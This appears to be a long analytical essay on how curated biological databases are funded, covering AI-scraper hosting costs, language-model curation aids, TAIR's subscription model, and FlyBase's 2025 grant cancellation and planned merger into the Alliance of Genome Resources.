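Hosting budgets used to depend mainly on the number of human visitors. AI scrapers, programs that copy websites in bulk to train language models or answer their users' questions, have weakened that link. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Web traffic, AI bots and open data* (2026) reports that traffic from AI bots and crawlers almost quadrupled in 2025, while total internet traffic grew by 19%.

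The best-documented case is Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia. *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025) describes a sharp rise in demand for Wikimedia's 144 million images, videos and other files since the start of 2024. Bandwidth for multimedia downloads grew by 50% over that period, according to Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers*.

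Bots also cost more per visit than people do. People tend to open popular pages, which a website stores in a cache close to the reader. Crawlers open everything, including pages that nobody has visited for months, which the main data centre has to supply. Wikimedia Foundation's *Bot traffic at Wikimedia* attributes 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic to bots. A cache does little to reduce this cost for a catalogue with 50 million feature pages, because almost none of them are popular enough.

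Reiser and colleagues report that scrapers slowed the TAIR database for real users and ignored its data-use policy. TAIR now uses an Amazon filtering service that blocks known scrapers and asks suspicious visitors to prove they are human, which has greatly reduced bot traffic. The article doesn't give the service's price, but it is a new item in the budget, and someone has to make sure the filter doesn't block readers.

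Surveys suggest that aggressive bots are a common problem. *The impact of AI bots and crawlers on open repositories* (Shearer and Walk, 2025) reports 66 responses from repositories around the world, more than 90% of which had encountered such bots, according to the Open Scholarship Policy Observatory. In GLAM-E Lab's *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?*, 39 of 43 museum, library and archive collections reported rising traffic, and 27 blamed bots gathering training data. These surveys probably exaggerate the problem because, as GLAM-E Lab acknowledges, institutions with a bot problem have more reason to answer a survey about bots.

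The added cost depends heavily on what the server has to do for each page request. *Primer PICKR* (2026) describes a small database of DNA primers, short sequences that laboratories use to copy genes, which runs on a $6-a-month hosting plan. Web crawlers made most of its first 100,000 queries without noticeably slowing it, because the slow computations had been done in advance. The same traffic would more easily slow a catalogue that runs a model for each request. Its maintainer can require a login to run the model and offer the stored data as a bulk download, preferably from a host that doesn't charge for traffic.

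### Language models as curators

Salaries dominate a curated database's budget, so the largest possible saving would come from software that does some of the curators' work. InterPro, a database of protein families, has used GPT-4 to write descriptions, and Reactome, which covers biological pathways, has built a prototype in which ChatGPT assists curators. *Multimodal knowledge expansion widget powered by plant protein phosphorylation database and ChatGPT* (2025), which describes both, warns that material gathered this way needs substantial manual checking before it enters a curated database. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (2026) describes a prototype at the Protein Data Bank that answers routine questions from scientists submitting protein structures and cites its sources. Human curators still handle unusual cases and annotate new structures.

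TAIR has looked at tools that sort incoming papers, pick out the genes they mention and suggest annotations for a curator to approve. Reiser and colleagues would label any machine-written summary as such. They give no accuracy figures, so it is hard to predict how much curator time the tools would save. TAIR holds 99,252 annotations of gene function based on experiments. If a model had written them all with 95% accuracy and nobody had checked them, nearly 5,000 would be wrong, and readers could not tell which. If curators check every annotation, they save only the difference between the time it takes to write one and the time it takes to verify it against the paper.

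Accuracy is easier to measure in interpretability catalogues, because a program can run the model and check whether a feature responds to what its label describes. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* gives an example from Neuronpedia, where an automatic label described a feature as concerning knowledge and understanding, particularly about technology, but tests showed that it responds to informal French. The error presumably arose because the example passages happened to discuss troubleshooting. In a separate trial on 14 neurons, explanations from the paper's program predicted activation correctly 75% of the time on average.

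It is less clear that repeated revision improves most labels. For each feature, the program compared the one-shot label with four successive revisions. If all five were equally good, each would rank first about 20% of the time. With the stronger models, the one-shot label ranked first for 17% to 21% of features, which is close to chance, though the paper treats it as evidence for revision. With GPT-4o mini, the one-shot label ranked first for 34% to 39%. A maintainer might do better to spend the extra money on testing the labels and flagging the ones that fail, so readers know where to be careful.

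For now, language models are more likely to change what curators do than to remove their salaries from the budget. TAIR's staff already cannot keep up with the literature, so faster curation would first reduce the backlog. Authors could help with almost no effort by including each gene's unique identifier in their papers. Different genes often share a short name, so people and software have to guess which one the author meant.

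### What a database is worth

A funder who sees a yearly bill of $2 million will ask what the money buys. Free databases have no market price, so economists have to estimate their value indirectly. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI), which hosts about 30 open databases, commissioned the most recent large study, Frontier Economics' *Open Data* (2026). Frontier surveyed more than 2,500 users and scaled their answers up to an estimated 520,000 direct users a year.

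The study asked users what they would pay to keep access to the databases, and the total came to £1.7 billion a year. Users also reported saving an average of 11 hours a week, worth £11.8 billion. The time they spent using the databases was worth £5.8 billion, and the study assumed the databases were worth at least that much to them, since they chose to spend the time. It also estimated £6.3 billion a year in returns on research that the databases made possible. These benefits overlap, so adding the figures together would count some of them twice.

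The willingness-to-pay estimate is about £3,300 per user, but the question was hypothetical, and respondents did not have to pay the amount they named. Many said that their own or their institution's budget limited that amount, which lowers the estimate. Keen users are also more likely to fill in the survey, which raises it. No one can tell from the survey how many users would actually pay £3,300.

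The estimate of time saved is even harder to interpret. It works out at about £22,700 per user per year, seven times what the same users said they would pay. Tight budgets may explain some of the gap. But respondents have to imagine working without the databases, and many would switch to another source or drop the research question rather than spend 11 more hours a week on it. If they drop the question, the loss is the value of the abandoned research, which could be larger or smaller than the value of the hours.

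The value of time spent is a flawed measure because faster searches can lower it. The estimate fell from £6.7 billion in 2021 to £5.8 billion, even though reported time savings rose. Frontier Economics suggests that access may have become more efficient or that usefulness may have declined, but this measure can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

All the totals depend on the number of users, which the consultants derived from 41 million internet addresses after several adjustments. Scrapers that operate from many addresses make such counts less reliable. The study also leaves out people who use EMBL-EBI's data through other websites. Over a third of respondents said they build such secondary resources, so the true number of beneficiaries may be much higher.

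When deciding about a single database, it is often more useful to start from the cost and ask how much benefit would justify it. According to FlyBase's grant application, more than 4,000 laboratories use the database, so the grant cost at most $532 per laboratory per year. If an hour of a researcher's time is worth $50, FlyBase covers that cost by saving each laboratory 11 hours a year, which is less than one hour a month. Survey estimates of the benefit would have to be enormously exaggerated for that conclusion to be wrong.

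The same calculation cannot show that full curation is worth paying for, because a frozen FlyBase would still save much of that time at first. Keeping two or three people instead of 16 would cost perhaps $400,000, so new entries, corrections and help for users have to justify the remaining $1.7 million. Their value grows with each year that the database would otherwise have gone without updates. A survey could estimate that value more closely by measuring how often researchers rely on entries added or corrected in the past year than by having them imagine that the whole database has disappeared.

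## Charging users: how TAIR replaced its grant with subscriptions

The Arabidopsis Information Resource (TAIR) has found out what users will pay in practice, whereas the EMBL-EBI survey could only record what they said they would pay. TAIR is the model organism database for *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed used as the standard laboratory plant. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for almost all of TAIR from 1999 to 2013. Since then the money has come from subscriptions, mostly from universities.

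### How the grant ended

NSF was giving TAIR $1.6 million a year before the cuts, the journalist Bob Grant reports in *Plant Data, for a Price*. The last grant provided level funding for a year from September 2009, followed by three years at 75%, 50% and 25% of that level, according to TAIR's *Historical Record of Discussion on Transition to Subscriptions* (2013), a collection of its letters to users and their replies. If the first year was worth $1.6 million, the last was worth $400,000.

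Many users wrote letters supporting TAIR, but NSF policy barred its programme officers from reading them until the decision was final. Eva Huala, TAIR's director, told users that NSF had no mechanism for funding the running costs of a long-lived database and wanted TAIR to look for other money, including subscriptions. The staff strongly resisted the idea. An editorial from that year, excerpted in *how to sustain oa databases* (Baker, 2009), called subscriptions "effectively unworkable" for TAIR. It argued that the scientists who would have to pay also gave the database their data, and would give less if charged for access.

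In 2010 TAIR asked companies for voluntary sponsorship, which would let it stay open without logins. Two agricultural companies, Dow AgroSciences and Syngenta, soon joined. But TAIR's staff write in *Sustainable funding for biocuration* that the experiment convinced them that voluntary payments always bring in less than compulsory ones and reward free riders. NSF and a British research council agreed to fund a new portal for Arabidopsis data, which opened in 2014. Its developers explain in *Araport* that this money was not for intensive human curation of gene function, so the part of TAIR's work that needed the most expert labour still had no funder. The portal took most of its gene summaries from TAIR.

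By August 2013, TAIR had only four staff members left. They founded a nonprofit, Phoenix Bioinformatics, to take over TAIR from the Carnegie Institution for Science, which had managed it for 14 years, according to *Leading plant database goes subscription* (2013). They hoped Phoenix could also help other databases in the same position. Companies had to subscribe from October 2013 and academic users from April 2014, seven months after the announcement.

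### Setting the prices

Phoenix chose to charge for access to TAIR. The data repository Dryad charges for deposits, but TAIR's own curators enter most of its data, so it had few depositors to charge, and a fee would have discouraged some of them. Phoenix adopted five rules to limit the harm of charging for access. Data would become free to everyone after a year. Subscriptions would be affordable and come in several sizes. Occasional readers could see a few recent pages each month for free. Students on courses that used TAIR would not pay, and neither would the lowest-income countries.

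Journal publishers often charge universities by size, using a US classification system. That system doesn't cover the foreign universities that made up most of TAIR's market, and it put nearly all of TAIR's US users in the same category. Size was also a poor predictor of how much a university used TAIR. Florida State University is large but used it little, while the smaller Dartmouth College used it heavily. Phoenix therefore sorted 685 institutions into four price tiers by their number of visits over a year, with 57 in the most expensive tier and 456 in the cheapest.

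It based each price on the subscriber's share of TAIR's total use:

price = (subscriber's use ÷ total use) × revenue needed

If TAIR needs $860,000 a year, a university responsible for 0.5% of its use would be charged $4,300 before any discount. Phoenix gave discounts to consortia and whole countries. One large contract costs less to administer than many small ones, and it covers students and poorer laboratories that would not have subscribed on their own. Charging by share of use raises the full amount only if every user pays the full price, so the target has to include a margin for discounts and for users who never subscribe.

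TAIR now bases each university's price on how many paid pages its members viewed in the previous July-to-June year. There are four price tiers, divided at 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 views. Institutions that subscribe together get 10% off. Librarians objected that a busy year could raise their price without warning, so Phoenix began selling contracts that set prices several years in advance. The University of California's *Fifth Amendment to the TAIR Subscription Agreement* (2026) covers eight campuses until March 2029, with increases of 3% a year. Companies pay according to their annual revenue. A government can buy access for every academic researcher in its country.

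Researchers whose universities don't subscribe can buy access themselves. TAIR's *Individual Subscription FAQ* explains that until 2025 they bought unlimited access for a month or a year, but now they buy units. One unit opens a gene page or a tool for 24 hours, and a file of recent data costs 25 units. A bundle of 300 units costs $500, or $200 for the first purchase in a 12-month period. Researchers also get 50 free units a year, enough for about one page a week, if they link their account to ORCID, a system of permanent identifiers for researchers. This prevents one person from collecting several free allowances. About 60% of individual users need no more than 350 units a year, so most could get by on the free allowance and one discounted bundle. But anyone who returns to the same gene page a week later has to spend another unit, which discourages the casual browsing that a catalogue is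 good for.

Subscribers mainly pay to see new data early. TAIR adds data every week and releases them to the public a year later, under a licence that lets anyone reuse them with credit. The main exception is its Gene Ontology annotations, which describe what genes do in a standard vocabulary that databases share. TAIR now makes these public every quarter, without the year's delay.

The licence also affects what survives if Phoenix closes. The University of California, Davis' *TAIR Subscription Agreement For Non-Profit, Governmental, and Educational Entities* (2014) allows users to run text-mining software on the data but not to copy large parts of the database or pass them on. When the contract ends, the university may keep what it has obtained, ask for one complete copy, and store it in an outside archive. That clause could preserve the database only if somebody asks for the copy while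 Phoenix can still supply it.

Charging for access also required new software to recognise subscribing universities by their network addresses and individual subscribers by their logins, and to count the free pages that everyone else opened. Phoenix wrote its own because it judged newspapers' paywall services too expensive and too limited. In 2015 the Sloan Foundation, a US charity, gave Phoenix a grant to build a version that other databases could use.

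### What the subscriptions pay for

Within a year of the first payments, subscriptions were bringing in $860,000 a year. This was close to TAIR's 1999 budget, but only 54% of the former $1.6 million grant. The money paid for overdue repairs and let curators continue at the pace they had reached by then. In 2026, Reiser and colleagues acknowledged that curation was still slower than at the peak of NSF funding. Phoenix fairly calls TAIR self-sustaining, though subscriptions support a smaller operation than the grant did.

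The table combines the subscriber numbers from these two accounts with more recent revenue shares from *The Arabidopsis Information Resource in 2024* (Reiser, Bakker and colleagues, 2024).

| Subscribers | Number, October 2015 | Number, August 2025 | Share of revenue, 2015 | Share of revenue, 2024 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions, plus consortia | 146 + 4 | 220 + 10 | 55% | 61% |
| Countries | 2 | 1 | 27% | 25% |
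| Companies | 10 | 5 | 16% | 10% |
| Individuals | 240 | 517 | 2% | 3% |

More than 95% of institutions renew, so TAIR has to replace at most about 11 of its 220 institutions a year. That is far easier to survive than losing a grant that supplies nearly all the funding. The national subscriptions are riskier. According to the 2024 report, they brought in as much money as 92 average institutions, but by August 2025 only one country still subscribed. Many subscribers also depend indirectly on public research money, so a general cut in science budgets could affect many of them at once. Reiser and colleagues say that TAIR still needs a well-funded research system.

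The size of the staff is harder to establish. The 2016 account of the subscriptions and the 2026 update each have nine authors from Phoenix, which suggests that the team stayed about the same size, but only two names appear on both. When TAIR began to revise its reference description of the Arabidopsis genome in 2022, nobody who had worked on TAIR's own earlier versions was still there. The team had to learn the work from online documentation, videos and colleagues at other databases. It found no grant for the project, so subscriptions paid for the computing and coordination, and more than 100 scientists elsewhere contributed their time. TAIR had hoped to finish by January 2024 but submitted the result in April 2025.

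Phoenix doesn't always cover its expenses either. In 2022 it had revenue of $1.9 million and expenses of $2.1 million, according to Intellispect's *Phoenix Bioinformatics Corporation*, which summarises US tax filings. These figures cover all of Phoenix's projects, so they don't show whether TAIR itself ran at a loss. The rewrite of TAIR's software began that year and may account for some of the gap.

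### Objections to the paywall

In 2009 users sent TAIR a long list of reasons why subscriptions would fail, many of which can now be checked. David Meinke, a plant geneticist at Oklahoma State University, made nine objections. He asked why he should give data to a database that only some scientists could read. TAIR processed annotations from 97 outside contributors in the year before academic subscriptions began and from 123 the following year, so the paywall did not drive contributors away, at least at first. Meinke also expected that people would share passwords and that revenue would be impossible to predict. TAIR recognises institutions by network address, which makes passwords matter less, and the high renewal rate makes most of the revenue fairly predictable.

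He was partly right that NSF would end up paying anyway, through the research grants of laboratories that subscribed. But other countries now share the cost. In the year to August 2015, the United States and China accounted for about 43% of TAIR's users and 61% of its institutional and government revenue. The rest of the world paid less than its share of use, but before subscriptions, US taxpayers had paid almost everything.

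Many critics expected use to fall, and visits to TAIR dropped by 2.3%, from 401,471 between 1 September and 7 November 2013, before academics had to pay, to 392,242 in the same weeks of 2015. Total page views rose. This is good evidence that the paywall did not cause a collapse in use, but weaker evidence that it harmed no one, because heavier use by subscribers could have offset the loss of occasional readers. In September 2015, only about half of the network addresses that visited TAIR belonged to subscribing institutions. No one can know how much use would have grown if TAIR had stayed free.

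Later traffic figures are hard to interpret. TAIR's *Celebrating 25 years of The Arabidopsis Information Resource* reports more than three million page views a month in 2023, about three times the 2013 figure. Gene pages, the most popular kind, averaged about 664,000 views a month in the year to October 2023, but Reiser and colleagues report well over 200,000 a month for 2024 and 2025. TAIR replaced its website between those counts and has begun to block AI scrapers. If scrapers accounted for much of the traffic in 2023, neither the earlier rise nor the later fall is good evidence about human readers.

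Unequal access remains a problem. Eric Lyons, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, pointed out in 2009 that scientists without a grant need the data to write their first application. Phoenix has given free access to teachers at more than 150 institutions in over 40 countries since 2014. Historically Black and tribal colleges in the United States can also get free access on request, as can institutions in the poorer countries that belong to Research4Life, which provides them with journals. None of these exemptions helps a new researcher at a small university in a wealthier country if the library doesn't subscribe. That researcher can use 50 units a year and year-old data, or pay perhaps $200 of their own money for more access.

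Michel Schneider, who led the annotation of plant proteins at Swiss-Prot, wrote in 2009 that free access to TAIR was essential to this work. Phoenix mainly addresses this concern by releasing Gene Ontology annotations early, so that UniProt can take them from the shared collection. Other databases, including Araport, continued to update from TAIR's public files after the paywall was introduced. Those files lack the past year's gene names, summaries and traits, so a reader who uses a free secondary database may think that nobody has studied a gene that TAIR described months ago. Magdalen Lindeberg raised a related problem. She ran a database about a bacterium that infects Arabidopsis, and its pages linked to TAIR for details of the plant's genes. An unsubscribed reader who follows such a link now uses up a unit.

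Phoenix can shorten the delay to help these readers, but libraries would then have less reason to subscribe. The one-year delay is a compromise, and there is no evidence on whether a six-month delay would have cost much revenue.

Nearly all of these figures come from Phoenix, which has an interest in showing that its model works. However, *Current status of the multinational Arabidopsis community*, a report by Arabidopsis researchers on their shared resources, describes the subscription model as innovative and successful.

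### Other ways of charging

Some databases charge for only part of what they offer. KEGG, a Japanese database of genes and biological pathways, charges both academics and companies for bulk downloads, but only companies have to pay to browse its pages. KEGG introduced the academic fee after a funding cut, and in 2014 new grants covered about a third of its costs. KEGG's arrangement is less harmful than TAIR's to occasional readers, but more harmful to people who build other resources from the data.

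BioCyc, a collection of databases on the genomes and metabolism of more than 20,000 organisms, began moving to subscriptions in 2016. It doesn't sell cheaper access to a single database, but EcoCyc, its database on the bacterium *E. coli*, is free to anyone who creates an account. Grants from the US National Institutes of Health and National Science Foundation pay part of BioCyc's costs, so subscribers don't have to cover everything, and BioCyc would still have one source of income if the other fell. But it has to keep winning grants as well as selling subscriptions.

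Karp (2016), in *How much does curation cost?*, calculated that curating one article for EcoCyc costs $219. At that rate, curating the roughly 4,000 articles published on Arabidopsis each year would cost $876,000, slightly more than all of TAIR's subscription revenue in 2015. Not every article needs full curation, and the cost per article may differ for a plant database. Still, the calculation helps explain why a database can fall behind the literature even when its subscribers keep renewing.

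From 1998 Swiss-Prot, the protein database that later became the curated part of UniProt, required companies to buy a licence but stayed free for academics. Its public funding had almost run out in 1996, and its founder, Amos Bairoch, had warned users that it might have to close. Their protests helped secure temporary support. The fee ended after the US National Institutes of Health began to fund UniProt in 2002. Charging only companies avoids most of the objections to TAIR's paywall, but it requires an industry that will pay. Companies supplied 16% of TAIR's revenue in 2015, or about $138,000, which would pay for one post at FlyBase's average cost.

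A database can also rely on voluntary payments. The preprint server arXiv asks institutions that use it to become members, and their contributions covered about a third of its running costs when Phoenix reviewed the options. FlyBase asks for a voluntary fee and has no plans to enforce it with a login.

In 2018, Gabella and colleagues compared twelve funding models for UniProt and rejected subscriptions as its main source of income. They found that most ways of charging conflicted with open access or were unfair to poorer users, and that some could not cover the full cost, though they might supplement other income. They preferred that research funders set aside a fixed percentage of their grant budgets for essential databases, and estimated that less than 1% of life-science research grants would cover all such databases worldwide. All three worked at the Swiss Institute of Bioinformatics,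 which helps to run UniProt and would benefit from such a scheme, but the estimate is plausible. Karp, who directs BioCyc, puts the cost of curating an article at 0.088% of the cost of the research behind it.

Getting funders to agree is difficult. The 2009 editorial on TAIR called for dedicated national funds and an international organisation to share the cost, but TAIR's grant still ran out four years later. With subscriptions, each library can decide for itself without waiting for other countries. Subscriptions would be riskier for UniProt than for TAIR, because so many other databases build on UniProt's entries and would have to negotiate for them or do without.

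### Where subscriptions can work

A database needs enough institutions to share its costs. In 2015 TAIR's institutional subscribers paid an average of about $3,200 each. At that price, a database with 15 subscribers would raise $48,000, which might pay for the servers but not for a curator. It could charge more, but it would then lose more income each time a library cancelled.

Those institutions also need budgets that can pay for a database. TAIR's 240 individual subscribers in 2015 together paid only about $17,000 a year. Libraries already know how to buy access to journals, and they renew unless somebody objects. A database for a field whose researchers work mainly in companies, in informal groups or on their own would need a different kind of customer, whose visits to the website it could identify.

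Subscriptions work only if the content is hard to get elsewhere. Araport was free and had some of the same data, but it depended on TAIR for newly curated findings. If another group had curated the same papers and released the results for free, many libraries would probably have cancelled. Subscriptions also depend on new entries. TAIR can release its old data because subscribers still want the latest year's work, but a database that had stopped adding entries would have to put its whole record behind a paywall.

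Age also helps a database attract subscribers. TAIR was free for 14 years, which gave it time to become part of plant biologists' daily routine. A new database that charges from the start may never attract enough users to find out whether they would pay. TAIR's staff suggest that a small database that has lost its grant may do better to archive its data or merge with a stronger resource than to look for subscribers.

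Finally, TAIR had time to prepare because NSF reduced its grant over four years. This kept some of the curators in their jobs while they tried sponsorship, waited for Araport and changed their minds about charging. Phoenix still needed about another year to build up its subscription revenue. A database that loses its grant suddenly would have to find another way to pay its staff for that long.

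## Preparing for the loss of a public grant: FlyBase and other US-funded databases

TAIR had four years to prepare for the end of its grant, but FlyBase had a few months at most. In May 2025 the US government cancelled the grant that supplied about 90% of FlyBase's money, and by October six long-serving staff had left. FlyBase is still online and published new releases in 2026, but the British team that does most of its new curation now depends on voluntary contributions from fly laboratories.

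### One grant, four teams

The National Human Genome Research Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), has been FlyBase's main funder since 1992. The institute paid Harvard University, which kept part of the money for its own staff and passed the rest to teams at Indiana University, the University of New Mexico and Cambridge. A partner's share is called a subaward, and it ends when the main grant does. The latest grant started in April 2024 and was due to run until January 2029, according to The Transmitter's *Fly database secures funding for another year, but future remains in flux*. At the 2024 rate, it would have provided about $7.8 million over the 44 months that remained after its cancellation.

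NIH stopped paying FlyBase's bills before the grant ended. Norbert Perrimon, the Harvard geneticist who held the grant, told The Transmitter in June 2025 that the payments had stopped about three months earlier. The government's complaint was about Harvard, which it accused of tolerating racial discrimination and antisemitism on campus, and it also cancelled billions of dollars of the university's other funding.

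A few years earlier, FlyBase had begun collecting voluntary fees from users to build up a second source of income. But Harvard reported the fees as supplementary income on the grant, so they were frozen along with it.

Harvard covered the salaries at first. In July Perrimon applied for more money from a programme run by Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The faculty refused on 8 August and, he said, gave him no explicit reason. A spokesman told The Harvard Crimson that the programme supported only the faculty's own senior and tenure-track professors (*Harvard Funding Cuts Endanger the Massive Fruit Fly Database*). Perrimon's main post was at the medical school. Three days after the refusal, eight Harvard employees learned on a video call that they would lose their jobs. The Transmitter's *Harvard University lays off fly database team* reported that they made up about a third of the FlyBase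 team. FlyBase's New Mexico site lost its curator at the end of August.

The other two teams found short-term money. The Indiana team had enough for a year, from the reserve funds of Thom Kaufman, a professor there, and an addition to a separate NIH grant for the Bloomington Drosophila Stock Center, which supplies laboratories with living fly strains. The Cambridge team had enough for one to two years, from European fly researchers, the university and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. In October FlyBase (2025) announced that it could operate for another year and thanked more than a dozen donors and supporters, including the Navigation Fund, an American charity.

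A US district judge ruled in September that the cancellation of Harvard's funding was unconstitutional. Harvard soon got most of its money back, but in October Perrimon still had no news of the FlyBase grant. By March 2026 the institute had restored funding for the US teams but not the terminated Cambridge subaward, according to Virtual Fly Brain's *FlyBase Funding* (2026).

Perrimon had said in June 2025 that FlyBase was in trouble only because its grant went through Harvard. That explains what happened to the American teams well, but what happened to Cambridge poorly. Other universities held the grants for FlyBase's partner project, the Alliance of Genome Resources, and those grants continued. However, Global Biodata Coalition's *Executive Director's Blog* (2025), from a group of research funders that promotes long-term support for biological databases, reported that new US restrictions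 on subawards to overseas partners were already disrupting other databases. If Indiana had held the grant, the American staff would probably have kept their jobs, but the British curators might still have lost their funding.

In the latest version of its appeal, edited on 15 July 2026, FlyBase still asks laboratories to pay every year for the Cambridge curators. UK grants continue to cover some related work in Cambridge, such as Gene Ontology annotation, but the core curation of genes and traits has no public funder.

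### What failed first

FlyBase lost staff first but kept its website online, since the server was a small expense. In August 2025, when it was losing a little over a third of its staff, it estimated that its remaining funds would keep the website running for about another year. Brian Calvi, who leads the Indiana team, predicted that the site would remain as a fixed copy but would "quickly get stale".

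The work most at risk was recording new findings. According to University of Cambridge's *Drosophila Genetic Database*, an emergency appeal from 2025, the cancelled grant paid five literature curators at the university. They record every new mutation and every artificial gene that researchers insert into flies, along with the traits each one produces. The Bloomington stock centre relies on these records to add new mutations to its collection. Without a record, a laboratory that needs a strain may never learn that it exists.

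According to the appeal, updates would stop after July 2025 without new money. The emergency gifts prevented this, and FlyBase published releases on 12 March and 18 June 2026. However, release dates don't show how many papers the curators got through, and a backlog can grow even when releases are on schedule.

Cuts to FlyBase could also harm databases that have their own funding. Wellcome still funds Virtual Fly Brain, a database of the fly's nervous system, but it gets its records of genes, mutations and fly strains from FlyBase. If FlyBase is no longer updated, Virtual Fly Brain will stop getting new data from it.

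VEuPathDB, a group of databases on parasites, fungi and the insects that spread disease, lost its website first. It averaged 46,000 users a month in 2023, according to BioMed Central's *Will a backbone of pathogen research be rescued* (2024). All twelve databases went offline when NIH support ended in 2024. VEuPathDB then announced that several charities and two universities had paid to bring them back within two or three weeks as a static resource, with no new data and little help for users. In both cases, emergency donors could fairly easily pay to keep a website up, but restoring a full curation team would have cost much more and needed funding for longer.

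In a survey that VEuPathDB ran, 1,811 users estimated that losing the database altogether would cut their laboratory's productivity by 74% on average. This estimate has the same weaknesses as the EMBL-EBI survey, and respondents could also define productivity however they liked. The question covered only total loss, whereas donors have mostly had to decide whether to pay for something better than a frozen copy.

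### Could fly laboratories replace the grant?

At the $250 a year that FlyBase suggests for each fly researcher, replacing the full 2024 grant would take

$2,127,948 ÷ $250 ≈ 8,500 contributors

On average, just over two people in each of the 4,000 laboratories that use FlyBase would have to pay. That is about 53% of fly researchers if the average laboratory has four, or about 27% if it has eight, as in FlyBase's own example. Either share would be very high for a voluntary fee.

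The need is now smaller, because the US teams have their funding back. The appeal gives no target for Cambridge and no total received, so the cost has to be estimated. Five curators at the grant's average of $133,000 per person would cost $665,000 a year. That average includes the server and American overheads, so the table also gives a lower figure of $80,000 per curator.

| What contributions would pay for | Yearly cost | Contributors at $250 | Laboratories with eight researchers |
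|---|---|---|---|
| The full 2024 grant | $2,127,948 | 8,500 | 1,064 |
| Five Cambridge curators at $133,000 | $665,000 | 2,660 | 333 |
| Five Cambridge curators at $80,000 | $400,000 | 1,600 | 200 |
| Two or three people to look after a frozen database | $266,000–$399,000 | 1,064–1,596 | 133–200 |

Between 200 and 333 laboratories of eight people would be 5% to 8% of the 4,000, which looks possible, but the money raised in 2025 is less encouraging. Indiana had collected about $75,000 by September, equivalent to 300 contributions of $250 and to 3.5% of one year's grant. By October the US teams together had raised about $150,000, enough to replace the grant for less than four weeks. The campaigners could still promise another year because the payroll had shrunk and because Kaufman's reserves, the stock centre's grant, Wellcome and Cambridge covered much of what remained.

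A few large donors also helped a great deal. Perrimon said one significant gift arrived after the donor read The Transmitter's coverage. A crisis attracts this kind of attention once, so it would be rash to budget for similar gifts the following year.

Some laboratories wanted to contribute but couldn't, because many research grants allow payment of an invoice for a service but not donations. In August 2025 FlyBase was still trying to set up a system of access fees in Cambridge and Indiana, and in October it still had no invoices to send. By March 2026, after the worst of the emergency had passed, Cambridge could accept card payments through the university's online shop and purchase orders from institutions that needed an invoice. FlyBase prefers card payments because all of that money goes to curation, while invoices create administrative costs.

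Even with a good payment system, FlyBase would still have free riders because, unlike TAIR, it withholds nothing from those who don't pay. Some of the money would also come from public research grants, as it does with TAIR's subscriptions, so US taxpayers might pay for some of the Cambridge curation that their government has stopped funding directly.

### Merging into the Alliance of Genome Resources

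FlyBase plans to move into the Alliance of Genome Resources in the long term. The Alliance joins the databases for fruit flies, nematode worms, yeast, zebrafish, frogs, mice and rats with the Gene Ontology Consortium, which maintains the standard vocabulary for gene functions. According to NIH's *Alliance Central* (2024), a central team builds a shared system for curating papers and the software that stores, searches and displays all the members' data. The member databases become "knowledge centers", whose curators still read the literature and submit their findings in a common format.

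After the merger, the seven databases no longer each need their own search system, genome browser and copy of BLAST, the sequence comparison tool. FlyBase has already handed over BLAST, and users can compare a gene across species without learning a new website for each one. The merged service still needs people who understand fly genetics, and their salaries take up most of the budget.

The National Human Genome Research Institute nevertheless paired integration with cuts. In May 2016 it told researchers that it would gradually reduce its support for five model organism databases, then $17.6 million a year in total, by 30% to 40%, or $5.3 million to $7 million a year, as BioEd Online's *Funding for model organism databases in trouble* reports. It also planned to stop being their sole funder by 2020, according to ASCB, the American Society for Cell Biology. Alliance Central received $5.2 million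 in 2024, so the new platform cost about as much as the smaller cut would have saved, before inflation. The two sums don't cover exactly the same databases or services, but they suggest that shared software would not recover its cost quickly.

Specialists mostly objected to the cuts. Saccharomyces Genome Database's *Support Model Organism Databases!* (2016) accepted that integration had advantages but warned that a 30% cut would cripple high-quality curation of yeast data. WormBase's *Please support Model Organism Databases (MODs)* (2016) took the same view and said that extracting findings from papers and annotating genomes would suffer. Writing in the journal *Development*, Bellen, Hubbard and colleagues feared that research would slow worldwide and more money would be wasted on duplicated work. These people ran the databases or depended on them, so they had reason to expect the worst.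 But much of the cut did happen at FlyBase, whose grant fell by 36% between 2020 and 2024. For the 2024 grant, FlyBase planned to rank data by how much the fly community needed them and curate the most important first, which is sensible at any budget but is also what a database would do if it could no longer cover everything.

A second worry is that a shared website will have no place for data that matter to only one species. WormBase, the nematode database, is the furthest along in the move and gives the best evidence so far. WormBase (2025) announced that release WS298, due in late 2025, would be its last. Its curators would go on reading papers, some of them more slowly during the move, and new findings could take several months to appear on the Alliance's site. The old website would stay up, with repairs only for critical faults, and would keep whatever the Alliance could not yet display,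 including some species' genomes. WormBase promised special attention to records that no other animal has in the same form, such as the worm's cell lineage.

Databases can merge without losing data, but readers may need to know that some data are on the new site and some are on an old site that is no longer updated. WormBase planned to add notices to selected pages to guide people between the two. One user replied to the announcement by offering to help maintain WormBase as a volunteer.

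FlyBase hopes to complete its own move by 2028. The emergency made the move more urgent but left fewer people to do the work. In June 2025, the emergency plan was to freeze the database during the move. By October, FlyBase aimed to continue curation while speeding up the move, which Perrimon expected to take two to three years.

The Alliance's funding is also concentrated. Its central grant comes from the same institute that funded FlyBase, goes through a single university, the California Institute of Technology, and ends in June 2029. Another NIH office contributed $300,000 in 2025, but that office's total support for the institute's projects fell from around $2 million a year to $926,502, according to NIH's *ODSS-NHGRI Collaboration* (2025). If the central grant failed, the software shared by all seven databases would be at risk. The Cambridge curators would still need to be paid after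 a successful merger, since FlyBase is asking laboratories to support curation into both FlyBase and the Alliance.

### How many databases are exposed

The Global Biodata Coalition keeps a list of 52 core resources, databases it considers essential to biology worldwide. In 2025 it counted 32 that received money from US federal agencies, and estimated that for 26 of them this was the main or a critical source of funding. US budget decisions could therefore threaten half the list. More are probably at risk, because the databases exchange data and those without US money depend on others that have it. At a meeting that year, representatives of more than half of the core resources present reported immediate harm from the changes in US policy. Some databases had paused updates, and others were looking for commercial partners or charging for training.

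The risk continued after Harvard won in court. Research!America's *Many sectors one message* reports that NIH terminated at least 19 grants in five days in July 2026, although terminations had slowed after a court ruling the year before. The risk also predates 2025. Gabella, Durinx and Appel cite a survey from the early 2000s in which 68% of 153 databases had an uncertain near future, with only one to five years of funding ahead.

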